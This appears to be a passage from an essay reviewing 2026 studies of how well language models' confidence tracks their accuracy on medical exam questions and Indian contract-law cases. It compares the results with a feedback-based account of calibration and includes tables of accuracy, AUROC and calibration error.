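*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could use its confidence to decide when to look something up. It tested Qwen2.5-32B on 500 questions from each of three medical sets. The sets were MedQA, which comes from the US medical licensing exam; the medical part of MMLU-Pro, which is broader; and MedXpertQA, which is for specialists.

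| Question set | Accuracy | Accuracy with lookup | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, medical | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 |
| MedQA | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 |
| MedXpertQA | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 |

Looking things up helped most on the specialist questions, where the model's confidence was almost no guide to which answers were wrong. A system that searched only when the model was unsure would have missed most of the benefit. The paper calls the confidence on the easier sets "well calibrated" on the basis of AUROC, which doesn't measure calibration.

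Lucky guesses explain part of the collapse. MedXpertQA has ten options per question. If the model knew about 5% of the answers and guessed the rest, it would get 14.8% right, and nearly two-thirds of its right answers would be lucky guesses. Even if it knew exactly which answers it was guessing, its AUROC would be only about 0.68.

Guessing explains less for newer models, which did much better on these questions. Qwen3.7-Plus got 57.5% of 200 sampled questions right, far above chance, but its AUROC was only 0.614, compared with 0.869 on MedQA. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 41% right with an AUROC of 0.408, so it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Its MedQA AUROC was only 0.542, but that figure is very uncertain because the model made just eight mistakes there.

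Answer consistency did little better on the specialist questions. In a sample of 200, its AUROC for Qwen2.5 was 0.522. She et al. report that the model kept giving the same wrong answer. Medicine was one of the subjects where repeated mistakes seemed likely.

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) measures calibration itself. A Qwen model was more than 99% confident in its answers to 68.9% of the English questions, but got only 65.6% of those questions right. In Arabic, it was that confident on 54.6% of the questions and got 52.0% of those right. The Arabic and English questions were different, so the results don't show how much of the gap comes from language.

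Adjusting the model's probabilities with a single number chosen using graded questions removed most of the calibration error. Jais, a weaker model, also had a low ECE after the same adjustment, but it gave almost every answer the same confidence, and its AUROC was no higher than 0.60.

### Contract law and a rule that changed

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three consumer chatbots on 60 short cases in Indian contract law. Each chatbot gave a verdict and a confidence score from 1 to 10. The researchers counted how many wrong verdicts had a score of at least 9.

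| Chatbot | Right | Average confidence | Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 of 60 (88%) | 9.4 | 4 of 7 wrong verdicts |
| Perplexity | 46 of 60 (77%) | 8.8 | 9 of 14 wrong verdicts |
| Meta AI | 41 of 60 (68%) | 9.1 | 19 of 19 wrong verdicts |

If a score of 9 means 90%, ChatGPT was overconfident by about 6 percentage points and Meta AI by about 23. Prompting the chatbots to act as a Supreme Court judge and give a definitive verdict may have raised these scores.

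Ten of the cases involved a 2018 change in the law. Courts used to have discretion over whether to make someone carry out a contract, but the new law generally requires them to. The chatbots got 60% of these cases right, compared with 81% of the others. John and colleagues suggest that older judgments outnumber newer ones in the training text and bias the models towards the old rule. If a model repeated this kind of mistake each time it was asked, its consistency would also be a misleading sign of accuracy.

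The evidence for this explanation is weak because accuracy was already falling across the earlier categories. It was 70% on damages and enforcement, so the drop to 60% is one extra mistake per chatbot. Access to current sources also wasn't enough to prevent errors. Perplexity searches the web, but it invented a seven-day notice period where the law requires at least thirty days.

### From exam questions to practice

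Exam writers usually supply the relevant facts and one right answer. A physician has to decide which facts to collect, and treatment can hide whether the diagnosis was correct. Similarly, when a case settles, a lawyer may not learn whether their judgment of it was correct. Steyvers and colleagues' confidence training improved calibration on medical and legal questions, but those questions also had answer keys.

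Legal answers can also change after a test's answer key is written. In 2022, India's Supreme Court ruled that the 2018 amendment didn't apply to earlier contracts, but it recalled that ruling in late 2024. A test written in 2023 might have marked the 2022 rule as correct. By 2026, the right response was that the question was unsettled, but Meta AI gave a definite answer with a confidence of 10.

Disputed outcomes make calibration harder to measure as well as harder to learn. Suppose a model makes yes-or-no diagnoses with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. If the experts who grade it are wrong in one case in ten, independently of the model, they will agree with it only 82% of the time. The model will look overconfident by 8 points although it is perfectly calibrated. If the experts and the model share a mistaken belief, the model can instead look more accurate than it is.

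Good exam results therefore can't settle the third prediction, that confidence trained on checkable tasks becomes unreliable where outcomes are late or disputed. A hospital could test this by recording a model's probabilities for every patient with a cough, then following up a random sample that includes patients who had no X-ray. That would show whether the model is calibrated on the cases that ordinary records miss.

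### The subjects compared

The table compares the feedback view's predictions with the results. Regularity is low for isolated facts because knowing one person's birthday doesn't help a model work out another's. A "yes" in the last column means that one set of questions was also harder for the model than the other, so the result can't separate the effect of feedback from that of difficulty.

| Subject | Feedback | Regularity | Prediction | Result | Confounded by difficulty? |
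|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with answer keys | Fast and exact | High | Better calibrated than other subjects | Better within one exam, but no better at similar accuracy | Yes within one exam, mostly not at similar accuracy |
| Open conjectures | Exact, but only once someone finds a proof | High | Overconfident | Forecast 62%, resolved 10% | Yes, and inflated by self-selection |
| Logic puzzles | Fast and exact | High | Well calibrated | ECE of 0.29 and 0.47 in two recent models | Yes |
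| Well-known facts | Exact, with plenty of text | Low | Well calibrated | ECE of 0.19 and 0.08 in the same two models | Yes |
| Local or little-known facts | Exact, with little text | Low | Overconfident | ECE from 0.34 to 0.68 | Yes |
| Medical exams | Answer key, with less text on specialist topics | Fairly high | Worse on specialist topics | AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.51 in one model | Yes |
| Contract-law cases | Answer key that can go out of date | Varies | Overconfident where the law has changed | 60% right on changed law and 81% on the rest, with high average confidence | Yes, and only ten cases involved changed law |
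| Medical and legal practice | Slow, incomplete and often disputed | Varies | Overconfident | Not tested by exam questions | Not applicable |
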